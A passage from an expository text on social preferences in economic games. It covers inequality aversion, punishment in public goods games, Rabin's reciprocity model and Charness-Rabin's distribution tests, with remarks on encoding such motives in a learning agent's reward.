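Punishment adds two terms to the material payoff. A player loses whatever the others deduct from her, and she pays *c* for each token she deducts from somebody else, with *c* between 0 and 1. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, *c* was about 0.2 for most of the punishments people chose.

Suppose a group of four has 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4. Three members are selfish and one is fair-minded, with an α of 4 and a β of 0.6. If one selfish member keeps his tokens while the other three members contribute everything, he has 44 and they have 24 each. The fair-minded member can deduct 25 tokens from him at a cost of 5, which leaves them both with 19. The selfish member would have earned 32 by contributing, so he contributes if he expects this punishment.

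The threat is credible only if she would carry it out. Each token she deducts from the free rider costs her 0.2 and brings her 0.8 closer to him. It also puts her 0.2 further behind each of the two members who contributed but do not punish. Her utility changes by −0.2 + (α/3)(0.8 − 0.4), which is positive if α is above 1.5. With an α of 4, her utility rises by the equivalent of a third of a token for each token she deducts.

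Proposition 5 generalises this example. Fehr and Schmidt call a player a "conditionally cooperative enforcer" if *a* + β is at least 1, so that she is willing to contribute when everyone else does, and if she also minds being behind enough to punish. With *n*′ enforcers in a group whose other members are all selfish, full contribution is an equilibrium if each enforcer satisfies

*c* < α / [(*n* − 1)(1 + α) − (*n*′ − 1)(α + β)]

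Adding enforcers makes the condition easier to meet, partly because each one then falls behind fewer contributors. In the example, two enforcers would each need an α of only 0.8.

A high α therefore has opposite effects in the two games. Without punishment, a person who hates being behind can respond to a free rider only by contributing less herself, which also hurts the other contributors. With punishment, she can lower his payoff without hurting them, and the more she minds being behind him, the more she will pay to do it. In the group above, one person with an α of 4 gets three selfish people to contribute everything when punishment is allowed, but all four contribute nothing when it isn't.

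Fehr and Schmidt calculate how often a randomly drawn group could enforce contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. With their calibrated weights, a group needs either one member with an α of 4 or two members with an α of 1. It fails if all four members have an α below 1 (0.6⁴, or 13 percent) or if three do and the fourth has an α of 1 (4 × 0.3 × 0.6³, or 26 percent). The remaining 61.1 percent of groups can sustain contributions, compared with 2.56 percent in the game without punishment, although the distribution of preferences is the same in both games.

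The jump is impressive, but 61.1 percent is only the chance that full contribution is an equilibrium. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, and Fehr and Schmidt have to argue separately that players will settle on full contribution because it is both efficient and equal. The figure also depends on the exact value of β. The 40 percent of people who offer half in ultimatum games could have any β above 0.5, and Fehr and Schmidt gave them 0.6. With a marginal return of 0.4, *a* + β is then exactly 1, the lowest value that Proposition 5 allows. A β of 0.55 would fit the ultimatum offers equally well, but then no one in the population would qualify as an enforcer.

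The model explains whom people punish better than its closest rival, Bolton and Ockenfels's model. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, most of the punishers were contributors, and most of their targets were free riders. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, a contributor compares her payoff with the group's average. Fining a fellow contributor lowers that average as much as fining a free rider, so she has no reason to prefer one target to the other.

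It is less clear that dislike of inequality motivates the punishers. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, had 320 people play a single round and, in half of the groups, redistributed the payoffs through a tax before anyone could punish. If people punish to reduce inequality, the tax should have given them less reason to do so. The tax did not significantly change the amount of punishment, and participants' inequality aversion, measured beforehand, did not predict who punished. In an exploratory analysis, richer members of very unequal groups did receive more punishment, but only when there was no tax.

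### Fines against contributors

In Proposition 5, only free riders risk a fine. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the four-player game, played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Some participants also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. This was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in Muscat and Athens, among other places, some participants punished high contributors as heavily as free riders.

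With punishment available, students contributed 90 percent of their tokens in Boston and 29 percent in Athens. Allowing punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and had no significant effect in the other five. Cities with more punishment of contributors had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90) and tended to be in countries where the rule of law is weak and people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

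A correlation across 16 cities does not show whether low cooperation leads people to punish contributors or punishing contributors lowers cooperation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment that varied how many people cooperated, and more cooperation led to more punishment of cooperators. If low cooperation does not produce this kind of punishment, the more likely explanation for the correlation is that fining contributors discourages them.

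Inequality aversion cannot explain these fines. A member who has contributed less than another is already ahead, and fining the other member increases that lead, so the punisher would have to enjoy being ahead. Punishing cost a third of what it destroyed in Herrmann and colleagues' game. At that price, the punisher's β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula would have to be −1.5 or lower, far below the −0.30 of Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's spiteful type. Revenge is a more plausible explanation. Across the whole sample, participants who were fined in one round punished contributors more in the next, presumably because contributors were the people most likely to have fined them.

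The cost of punishing creates a further problem for the model. When *c* is a third, one enforcer in a group of four is never enough, however high her α. With the calibrated weights, a group needs two members with an α of 4 or three with a β of 0.6. Only about 20 percent of groups meet this requirement, yet students in Boston contributed 90 percent of their tokens.

Whether punishment supports cooperation can depend on the rules of the game, even in the same place. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in Southern Europe, where punishment of contributors is common. Such punishment undermined cooperation in the standard game, as Herrmann and colleagues had also found. In a second version, where the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, participants punished less, contributions rose substantially and the groups ended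 up better off.

### Money lost to punishment

In the equilibrium of Proposition 5 nobody actually punishes, because the threat is enough. Carrying out the threat would destroy most of the group's gain from contributing. In the example with one enforcer, the four players have 116 tokens between them after one member keeps his endowment. The punishment destroys 30 of these and leaves 86, six more than they would have had if nobody had contributed.

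Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested whether the gains usually cover such losses. They varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds, marginal return and whether players could chat, and had 7,100 people play under 360 sets of conditions. They scored each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what the group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everybody did.

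In the first wave of games, allowing punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. (Contributions without punishment were much higher than in Fehr and Schmidt's table, partly because these averages cover every round and because some groups could talk.) In a second wave, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the drop could have been due to chance.

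Results varied widely around these averages. Under one set of conditions in the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and under another it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81. Communication mattered most. When the researchers removed the information about whether players could chat from their statistical model, its error rose by 60 percent, more than three times as much as when they removed any other feature. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could chat. The cost of punishing relative to its impact was almost useless for predicting how well a group would do, although Fehr and Schmidt had predicted less cooperation when punishing costs more. Alsobay and colleagues caution that the weak predictive value of this cost may be due to a flaw in their model.

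People are poor at predicting how punishment will affect a group. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict how groups would do with punishment under 20 new sets of conditions. The academics did no better than the public, and the average forecast from each was not much better than guessing the same number every time. None of the 553 people beat the statistical model. A designer who relies on judgement to decide whether agents should be able to fine one another will therefore probably be wrong about as often as these academics were.

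Groups may learn over time to punish without wasting many resources. In their 2006 review, Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in which people could choose between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. Both selfish and fair-minded participants came to prefer the group with punishment. Its members fined free riders at first, but eventually everyone contributed and the fines stopped.

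### Members who benefit unequally

In all of these games, every member gets the same return from the public good. Fehr and Schmidt predicted that if the good is worth much more to some members than to others, cooperation may be impossible even when the return is high and members can punish each other. They did not test this prediction.

Suppose each token in the project returns 0.9 to three members and 0.3 to the fourth. If all four contribute their 20 tokens, the three earn 72 each and the fourth earns 24, all more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. If the fourth contributes nothing while the others give everything, she earns 38 and they earn 54 each. Each token she contributes lowers her earnings by 0.7 and puts her another 1.6 behind each of the others, so no α or β would make her contribute voluntarily. The others are ahead of her even when she gives nothing, so their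 dislike of inequality gives them no reason to fine her. She can therefore keep her tokens, even with weights that would enforce full contribution if returns were equal.

Experiments with unequal endowments have produced broadly similar results, though they test a different kind of inequality. Andersson and colleagues cite work by Todd Cherry and others in which groups contributed less when some members started with more money than others, and later work that traced the drop to the richer members.

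## Kindness and intentions in the prisoner's dilemma

Revenge probably explains many of the fines against contributors in public goods games, but it is hard to write into a reward function because whether someone wants revenge depends on what she thinks another person meant to do to her. Two pairs of people can take the same actions and earn the same money while having different beliefs about each other's intentions, and a reward that depends only on actions and outcomes is the same for both pairs.

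Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, gave the first precise model of such motives. He based it on three stylised facts. People will sacrifice some of their own payoff to help those who are kind, they will do the same to punish those who are unkind, and both motives affect behaviour more when the sacrifice is smaller. The first two facts make up reciprocity. For example, Rabin expects most responders in an ultimatum game to refuse 10 cents out of a dollar, but the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million.

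### How Rabin measures kindness

Rabin judges a player's kindness by comparing what she gives the other player with what she could have given him. Suppose she believes he will choose a certain strategy. Each of her own strategies then leads to a pair of payoffs, one for her and one for him. Rabin sets aside the wasteful pairs, meaning those where another available pair would give one of them more and the other no less. Among the remaining pairs, he finds the highest and the lowest payoff for the other player. The midpoint between these two is the other player's *equitable payoff*. Her kindness to him is

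*f* = (what she gives him − his equitable payoff) / (the most she could give him − the least she could give him)

The denominator also includes wasteful pairs. If she cannot affect his payoff, her kindness is zero. Otherwise it lies between −1 and 1/2, and it falls below −1/2 only if she chooses a wasteful pair.

She also has to judge how kind he is being to her. This depends on what she thinks he will do and on what she thinks he expects her to do, because the same act can be a favour if he expects one thing of her and an injury if he expects another. Her judgement of his kindness, *g*, comes from the same formula with the roles reversed. If *x* is the material payoff she expects, her utility is

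*U* = *x* + *g*(1 + *f*)

When she thinks he is being kind, *g* is positive and she gains by being kind in return, but when she thinks he is being unkind, *g* is negative and she gains by hurting him. The 1 in the brackets does not affect her choice. Rabin includes it so that unkind treatment lowers her utility, and revenge can reduce this loss but not turn it into a gain.

A *fairness equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each player maximises this utility and is right about both what the other will do and what the other expects. The mathematics comes from psychological game theory, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed for games that already include emotions. Rabin added a way to derive the emotions from an ordinary table of material payoffs.

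### Two equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma

Rabin's prisoner's dilemma multiplies the payoffs used earlier by a number *X*, so that he can change the stakes without changing anything else:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4*X*, 4*X* | 0, 6*X* |
| **Row defects** | 6*X*, 0 | *X*, *X* |

If the column player cooperates, the row player can give him 4*X* or nothing. His equitable payoff is 2*X*, so her kindness is (4*X* − 2*X*)/4*X* = 1/2 if she cooperates and −1/2 if she defects. If he defects, she can give him 6*X* or *X*. His equitable payoff is then 3.5*X*, and her kindness is again 1/2 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting. The same numbers describe his kindness to her, which gives her these utilities:

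| What both players expect | She cooperates | She defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both will cooperate | 4*X* + 0.75 | 6*X* + 0.25 |
| Both will defect | −0.75 | *X* − 0.25 |

If both expect cooperation, defecting earns her another 2*X* in money but reduces her payoff from kindness by 0.5. She prefers to cooperate if *X* is below 1/4, and mutual cooperation is then a fairness equilibrium. If both expect defection, defecting earns her more money and hurts someone who is hurting her, so mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes.

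The threshold of 1/4 does not correspond to an actual sum of money, because Rabin does not specify a unit for *X*. In their 2006 review, Fehr and Schmidt object that players' behaviour in the model changes if the same payoffs are expressed in a different currency. If *X* is 20 cents, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when payoffs are measured in dollars (0.20) but not when they are measured in cents (20). The model implies only that cooperation becomes harder as the stakes rise.

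Rabin's utility can also differ between outcomes with the same material payoffs. In another of his examples, two shoppers reach for the last two cans of soup. If both grab or both hold back, each gets one can, and if only one grabs, he gets both. If a can is worth *X*, each shopper's utility is *X* + 0.75 when both hold back and *X* − 0.25 when both grab. A reward based only on the number of cans would be the same for both outcomes, even though one is friendly and the other hostile.

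### Why changing the payoffs is not enough

A designer might try to avoid beliefs by changing the numbers in the table, for example by adding a bonus for mutual cooperation. This works in the prisoner's dilemma, but Rabin shows with another standard game, the battle of the sexes, that it cannot work in general. A couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but she prefers the opera and he prefers boxing:

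| | He goes to the opera | He goes to boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **She goes to the opera** | 2*X*, *X* | 0, 0 |
| **She goes to boxing** | 0, 0 | *X*, 2*X* |

Suppose first that she thinks he will go to boxing and that he expects to meet her there. Given what he expects, he is doing the best he can for both of them. His kindness is zero, so she considers only her own payoff and goes to boxing, where she gets *X*, rather than to the opera, where she gets nothing.

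Now suppose she still thinks he will go to boxing, but thinks he expects her to be at the opera. Then he is giving up *X* to deprive her of 2*X*, and his kindness is −1. Her utility is *X* − 1 if she joins him at boxing and 0 if she goes to the opera, so she goes to the opera if *X* is below 1. He reasons the same way about her, so there is a fairness equilibrium in which they spend the evening apart out of spite.

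In both cases, the possible moves are the same and he goes to boxing. If her utility depended only on what the two of them did, (boxing, boxing) would have to be better for her than (opera, boxing) in the first case and worse in the second. No numbers can satisfy both conditions. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, rechecked the model's mathematics and confirmed that this argument is valid.

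Rabin mentions a reply by Van Kolpin, who argued that conventional game theory can handle such games if a player's beliefs count as part of her strategy. Baumann and Baumann show that the obvious way of doing this fails, because a player who can choose her beliefs will choose pleasant ones. With *X* at 0.2, a player in mutual defection has a utility of −0.05, but she could raise it to 1.45 by choosing to believe that the other player is cooperating. Mutual defection with accurate beliefs would then no longer be an equilibrium. They also cite a more elaborate construction that works, in which each player has two utility functions and the second matters only when the first is tied. Rabin's narrow conclusion that new payoffs for the physical actions are not enough is therefore correct.

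### Beliefs in a learning agent's reward

In the earlier example of two people picking apples, a designer could make an agent's reward depend on who was ahead by adding both running totals to the state. Rabin's utility would also require the state to include what the agent expects the other player to do and what it thinks the other player expects it to do. The designer cannot observe these beliefs in the environment, but she could read them from the agent's own predictions or estimate them from past play. For example, she might assume that a partner who has seen the agent cooperate in nine rounds out of ten expects it to cooperate again.

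With either method, the reward for the same action changes as the agent and its partner learn. Reading the beliefs from the agent's predictions also creates the problem that Baumann and Baumann found in the obvious version of Kolpin's reply. If the agent can increase its reward by changing its predictions, it will learn to expect kindness from everyone. To prevent this, the designer would have to train the predictions for accuracy alone, with no influence from the reward.

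### When the other player has to cooperate

The battle of the sexes proves that some conceivable preferences depend on beliefs, but not that people have such preferences, and the prisoner's dilemma provides little evidence that they do. Rabin points out that people sometimes cooperate with each other and sometimes both defect. Inequality aversion can explain both outcomes, but unconditional altruism cannot, since anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator in this game would also cooperate with a defector.

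Suppose *X* is 1. If the column player cooperates, an inequality-averse row player gets a utility of 4 if she cooperates and 6 − 6β if she defects, where β is the weight she puts on being ahead. She cooperates if β is at least 1/3. If he defects, she defects too, because cooperating would leave her 6 behind and defecting gives her 1. So when both players have a β of at least 1/3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, even though neither player cares about the other's intentions.

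The two models make different predictions if the column player has no choice but to cooperate. The row player still chooses between 4*X* for each of them and 6*X* for herself. An inequality-averse player with a β of at least 1/3 cooperates as before, because only the payoffs matter to her. Rabin's player defects, however low the stakes, because a person with only one option has a kindness of zero. Rabin thinks nobody is grateful to a person for doing what he has to do, though he concedes that the psychological evidence supports a less extreme version of this than his model assumes.

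An experiment by Kevin McCabe and colleagues came close to this test. Fehr and Schmidt report that two-thirds of second movers acted kindly after a first mover had chosen to be kind, compared with one-third when the first mover had no other option. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a third of people responded to the outcome alone, and another third responded only when the first mover had chosen to be kind.

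Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels found no such effect. First movers in their experiment could raise the second mover's payoff by 400 by giving up 100 of their own. Second movers who had received this favour were slightly less generous to their partners than those whose partners had no chance to do one, though the difference could have been due to chance.

### Offers the proposer could have made

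Ultimatum games provide clearer evidence, because experimenters can hold an offer fixed and change what else the proposer could have offered. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) showed that responders refuse identical offers at different rates depending on the proposer's alternatives. In each of its four games, the proposer could keep 8 points and offer 2. The alternative was to offer 5 points in one game, 8 in another and 0 in a third, while the fourth game had no alternative.

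Inequality aversion implies that responders refuse an offer of 2 points out of 10 at the same rate in all four games. With the weights that Fehr and Schmidt calibrated, that rate would be 70 percent. In Rabin's model, the proposer's alternative determines whether the offer is kind. If he expects the responder to accept and could have offered 5 instead, her equitable payoff is 3.5 and his kindness is −1/2. If his only alternative was to offer nothing, her equitable payoff is 1 and his kindness is 1/2.

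The refusal rates come from a later article by the same experimenters and from a survey, Cooper and Kagel (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences*:

| Proposer's other option | Kindness of offering 2 | Responders who refused 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 5 | −1/2 | 44% |
| None | 0 | 18% |
| Offer 0 | 1/2 | 9% |

The order of the rates fits Rabin's model, and their size contradicts Fehr and Schmidt's prediction. But Rabin's model implies that nobody should refuse an offer that the proposer had to make, and 18 percent did. Cooper and Kagel are unsure how to interpret this figure. Gary Charness and Rabin had 36 people choose between getting 200 while someone else got 800 and both getting nothing, and all 36 took the 200. They decided before learning which role they would have, which may have made them more tolerant of inequality. Some of Falk and colleagues' responders may also have failed to realise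 that the proposer had no choice.

The game in which the proposer could have offered 8 reveals a problem with Rabin's measure of kindness. Offering 2 instead of 8 has a kindness of −1/2, the same as offering 2 instead of 5, yet responders rejected the offer of 2 significantly less often when the alternative was 8. Presumably they did not blame a proposer for not leaving himself with only 2. The equitable payoff cannot reflect this because it depends only on what the responder could have received, not on what the proposer would have had to give up.

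Proposers seem to have anticipated these reactions. Only 31 percent offered 2 when they could have offered 5. The share rose to 73 percent when the alternative was to offer 8, and every proposer offered 2 when the alternative was to offer nothing.

John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser varied what the proposer knew. Their players divided 100 chips. In one version, each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal division of the money gave the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal divisions much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value.

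### Choices made by dice

Another way to remove intentions is to let chance make the first move. In 1995, Sally Blount found that responders would accept less from a random device than from a proposer who stood to gain. Her results also depended on the procedure. Most of her participants chose their moves for both roles before learning which one they would have. When she told participants in advance that they would be responders and showed them how the offers were distributed, the share who would accept a dollar or less from a human proposer rose from below 35 percent to above 60 percent.

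Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, designed an experiment to avoid such problems. Two players started with 12 points each. The first could take up to 6 points from the second or give her up to 6, and the experimenters tripled whatever he gave. The second player could then reward him by giving him up to 18 points, or punish him by spending up to 6 points, each of which took away 3 of his. In one treatment the first player chose his own move. In the other, an experimenter determined his move by rolling two dice in front of the second player. The dice produced each move about as often as people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, so second players had no reason to consider the dice less fair than a person.

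Second players stated in advance how they would respond to every possible move. If the first player chose to take 6 points, they reduced his income by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.4 points if dice determined the move. If he gave 6 points, they rewarded him with 6.6 points when he had chosen to and 1.4 when the dice had decided. Across all moves, each additional point he gave, or each point fewer he took, made their response more favorable to him by about 1.2 points when he chose the move and 0.3 when the dice did.

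Among the 23 second players who faced dice, 30 percent never rewarded or punished anyone, while none of the 33 who faced a human choice behaved that way. But 39 percent of those who faced dice still rewarded or punished consistently, although nobody had meant them any good or harm. Both pure theories therefore fail, because inequality aversion predicts the same response in the two treatments and a theory based only on intentions predicts no response to dice.

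The evidence that intentions matter is stronger for punishment than for reward. In an experiment by Charness, workers who received higher wages put in more effort even when a random device had set the wage. In an experiment by James Cox, people who received money from a trusting partner returned only about a third more than people who received the same amounts from the experimenter. Fehr and Schmidt concluded in 2006 that concern for equality and for the total payoff explains kind behaviour better than reciprocity does. Their conclusion took into account the dice experiment, an early version of which had circulated since 2000.

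These experiments show that people respond to more than the final distribution of money, but a designer could reproduce most of the results without representing beliefs. The treatments differed in the proposer's other option, or in whether a person or a pair of dice made the move. A designer can record these facts in the state and let the reward depend on whether the other player passed up a fairer option. The experiment with chips came closer to Rabin's claim because only the proposer's knowledge differed, but the responders were told what he knew, so a designer could record that too. None of the experiments compared people who had the same options and information but different beliefs about what the other player expected, as in the battle of the sexes.

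### More players and moves in sequence

Rabin's model covers only two players who move at the same time and know each other's payoffs. In a larger group, a player may feel friendly towards some members and hostile towards others, but she cannot act on both feelings in a public goods game without punishment.

Sequential games cause a different problem. Fehr and Schmidt point out that when the second mover in a prisoner's dilemma can see what the first mover has done, Rabin's model allows an equilibrium in which she plans to cooperate whatever he does. If he cooperates, she never has to respond to defection, so the model doesn't require her plan for that case to make sense. Ordinary game theory has the same problem with empty threats in the ultimatum game, which it solves by requiring subgame perfection.

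The model also has too many equilibria to predict much. When the stakes are low enough for kindness to matter, there is usually a friendly equilibrium and a hostile one. Rabin shows that, given a technical condition on the kindness formula, every game has an equilibrium in which neither player is kind, but some games have no friendly equilibrium. He traces this asymmetry to self-interest, which can tempt people to be mean to someone kind but never to be kind to someone mean.

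Rabin gives an example in which the model probably predicts too little cooperation. One partner in a project has to leave and can either dissolve it, for 5*X* each, or trust the other to finish it. The other can then share the proceeds, for 6*X* each, or take all 12*X*. If the first partner trusts the second and expects him to share, he is also serving his own interest, so in the model his kindness is zero and the second partner takes everything. Rabin thinks it plausible that many people would reward the trust.

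In 2004, Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the model to games with any number of players who move in sequence. The players revise their beliefs about each other's intentions as the game proceeds, and each plan has to make sense at every point the game could reach. The second mover in the prisoner's dilemma can then match the first mover's choice to cooperate or defect. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also measure kindness in money, so its effect does not fade as the stakes rise.

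Their model still has many equilibria, some of them strange. Falk and colleagues give an example from the game with the dice. Suppose everyone expects the second player to spend 6 points punishing a theft of 5 points but nothing punishing a theft of 6. She would end up with 1 point after the smaller theft and 6 after the larger one. Under the model, the larger theft is therefore friendlier, which justifies punishing the smaller one. A proper test of the model would require asking players what they think others expect of them, which Falk and colleagues did not do.

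Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher combined intentions with inequality aversion in a 2006 model. A player considers another's act kind if it leaves her with more than him. She gives this judgement full weight if he could have changed the distribution and less weight if he could not. The model predicts a weaker but still positive response when dice determine the move, as in the experiment, and it fits those results better than theories based on intentions or inequality aversion alone. However, Falk and Fischbacher helped run the experiment, and Fehr and Schmidt note that the better fit requires a significantly more complex model. Most models of this kind also give each person a single weight for both rewarding and punishing, but when first players chose their own moves, 21 percent of second players only rewarded and 15 percent only punished.

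### Beliefs about other people's altruism

Beliefs can determine whether people cooperate even if their utilities depend only on outcomes. In Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, each player puts an unconditional weight *w* on the other's money but does not know the other's weight. She has to estimate the probability *q* that he will cooperate. With the payoffs 4, 0, 6 and 1, she cooperates if

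*w* ≥ (1 + *q*)/(5 − *q*)

The threshold rises from 1/5 if she is certain he will defect to 1/2 if she is certain he will cooperate, the same two values as in the earlier analysis of altruism. Because greed (a gain of 2) exceeds fear (a loss of 1) in this game, a player who becomes more optimistic needs more altruism to cooperate, and there is only one equilibrium in which both players follow the same rule.

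When fear exceeds greed, optimism makes cooperation easier. In one of Hashidate's examples, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 2. The threshold is (2 − *q*)/(2 + *q*), which falls from 1 to 1/3 as *q* rises from 0 to 1. If people's weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, universal defection and universal cooperation are both equilibria.

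The first of these equilibria is fragile. If people expected even 10 percent of others to cooperate, 14 percent would cooperate, and if people then adjusted their expectations to match behaviour, cooperation would rise until everyone cooperated. The example also assumes that nobody has a weight below 1/3, whereas almost half of the people in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave away no significant amount.

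Hashidate attributes the two equilibria to private information, but they exist without it. If two players know that each has a weight of 0.6, each does best to match the other's choice. The paper's result for players who know each other's weights is unreliable when fear exceeds greed. It implies that two completely selfish players would cooperate with certainty, although defection strictly dominates cooperation for both.

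The threshold also falls as mutual cooperation becomes more rewarding, provided the player thinks the other might cooperate. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which raising the mutual cooperation payoff from 3 to 6, with the other payoffs fixed, increased cooperation from 23 to 60 percent. Rabin's model and inequality aversion also predict an increase, because exploiting a cooperator becomes less profitable, so this result does not favour any of the three.

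A designer could give a learning agent Hashidate's utility as an ordinary reward, equal to the money the agent earns plus *w* times the money its partner earns. The reward for each outcome would stay the same while the agent learned from experience how often others cooperate. With Rabin's utility, the reward for an outcome would change whenever the agent revised its view of what its partner expected.

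## Tests that pull the motives apart

A reward defined as a weighted sum of everyone's money is easy to write once someone has chosen the weights, but altruism, inequality aversion and reciprocity imply different weights, some of them negative. Ultimatum and public goods games don't distinguish these motives well, because different motives often lead to the same act. For example, a responder who refuses a low offer may be acting from inequality aversion or reciprocity, since refusing both makes the payoffs more equal and punishes the proposer.

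*Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) reported 29 games designed to separate the motives. The 467 participants, in Barcelona and Berkeley, made 1,697 decisions. In the simplest games, one person chose between two ways to divide money between herself and a stranger who had no say. Payoffs were counted in units, and 100 units were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and $1 in Berkeley.

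### Paying to help someone who is ahead

The table shows all the two-person choices of this kind. Its last column gives the share of people who would take the second option with the weights Fehr and Schmidt fitted to ultimatum games.

| First option (self, other) | Second option (self, other) | Chose the second | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 400, 750 | 69% | 30% at most |
| 400, 400 | 375, 750 | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley | 0% |
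| 200, 800 | 0, 0 | 0% | 70% |
| 700, 200 | 600, 600 | 73% | 70% |
| 600, 300 | 500, 700 | 33% | 0% |
| 800, 0 | 400, 400 | 22% | 40% |

The prediction is accurate when a person who is ahead can pay 100 to make the payoffs equal, but inaccurate whenever one of the options leaves her behind. When both people would otherwise have received 400, about half the participants accepted 375 so that the other person could have 750. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula that option is worth 375 − 375α, which exceeds 400 only if α is below −1/15. These participants must therefore value the other person's gains even when he has more than they do.

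How much people value another person's gain depends on how the two payoffs compare. In both the fourth and fifth rows, giving up 100 raises the other person's payoff by 400. When this made the two payoffs equal, 73 percent did it, but only 33 percent did when it left them with less than the other person.

Charness and Rabin also asked people to choose for two strangers, without telling them what they would receive themselves. When the alternative to 400 each was 750 for one stranger and 375 for the other, 54 percent chose the unequal division. When the alternative was 1,200 for one and nothing for the other, only 18 percent chose it, although the total was higher. Only 24 people faced the first choice and 22 the second, but the difference is large and suggests that people care about both the total and whoever gets least.

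### A formula with room for several motives

Charness and Rabin wrote a utility function that includes the rival theories as special cases. A player's utility is

(1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × other's payoff, if she is ahead

(1 − σ) × own payoff + σ × other's payoff, if she is behind

Both weights fall by θ if the other player has misbehaved. Fehr and Schmidt's β equals ρ, and their α equals −σ, so inequality aversion means that ρ is positive and σ is negative. A competitive person, who wants to beat the other player, has a negative σ and a ρ that is negative or zero. In Charness and Rabin's own proposal, called social-welfare preferences, both weights are positive and ρ is larger.

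A version for any number of players shows where such weights could come from:

*U* = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ[δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

Here λ is how much she cares about the group, and δ divides that concern between the worst-off member's payoff and the total payoff. With two players and both parameters at 0.5, she puts a weight of 0.4 on the other player's payoff when he is behind her and 0.2 when he is ahead, so she never wants to lower his payoff.

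In the two-person games without a first mover, 97 percent of choices fit social-welfare preferences for some values of the weights, and 75 percent fit inequality aversion. This measure is lenient, because in many games a theory allows either option. When a theory allowed only one option, social-welfare preferences predicted the choice correctly 87 percent of the time and inequality aversion 46 percent.

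Few people paid to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff. Across all the two-person games, participants took 17 percent of their opportunities to lower the other player's payoff without gaining anything. They did so less often when it reduced inequality (15 percent) than when it increased it (22 percent). When a sacrifice was consistent with inequality aversion but not with social-welfare preferences, 8 percent paid, compared with 35 percent when the reverse was true. Charness and Rabin caution that the sacrifices in the second group cost less on average.

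Social-welfare preferences alone cannot explain why anybody refuses an ultimatum offer, so Charness and Rabin add a reciprocity term, θ. In some of their games, the first player could take a fixed outcome or let the second player decide. When he had passed up 550 each, the share of second players who would pay 25 to give him another 350 dropped from 48 to 7 percent in Barcelona and from 50 to 18 percent in Berkeley. Second players were no more generous when he had passed up an option that was good for him and bad for them. Few punished him, even after he had turned down an equal split. Only about one second player in ten destroyed 800 of his payoff and 200 of her own, far fewer than refuse such offers in ordinary ultimatum games. Participants played both roles and stated their choices in advance, which may have made them more lenient.

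Charness and Rabin fitted one set of weights to all 903 second-player choices and estimated ρ at 0.42 and σ at 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Both weights fell by about 0.11 after misbehaviour. The estimate of σ is near zero because opposing preferences cancel out, not because people are indifferent to anyone who is ahead of them. 31 percent of participants denied a stranger an extra 350 that would have cost them nothing, while about half paid for a stranger to have it.

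Even the majority's choice can differ from what the fitted parameters predict. In the fifth row of the table, someone with a ρ of 0.42 and a σ of zero values the first option at 474 and the second at 500, so she would give up the 100, but two-thirds of the participants kept it.

### Objections about economics students

*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) reached a similar conclusion. Its participants, about 380 undergraduates in economics and business, chose among divisions of money between three people. The chooser's own payoff was the same in every option, so self-interest could not affect the choice. Concern for the total and for the lowest payoff both had substantial effects, while dislike of inequality had no significant effect. Fehr and Schmidt's model fit the choices better than Bolton and Ockenfels's,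 but Engelmann and Strobel attributed this to cases where reducing inequality also helped the worst-off person.

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) objected in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that economics students are unusual. Most economics and business students preferred the larger total to equality, but students of other subjects and junior bank employees preferred equality. *The Role of Equality, Efficiency, and Rawlsian Motives in Social Preferences*, an earlier reply by Fehr and Schmidt, reported the same preference for equality among senior citizens and academics from various disciplines.

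The objection seriously limits how well Engelmann and Strobel's results generalize to other people. It is less serious for Charness and Rabin's results. Most of Charness and Rabin's participants in Barcelona studied economics or business, while those in Berkeley came from many disciplines, yet nearly the same share in each city paid 25 to give a stranger 350. Both groups were students, however.

### The same person in four games

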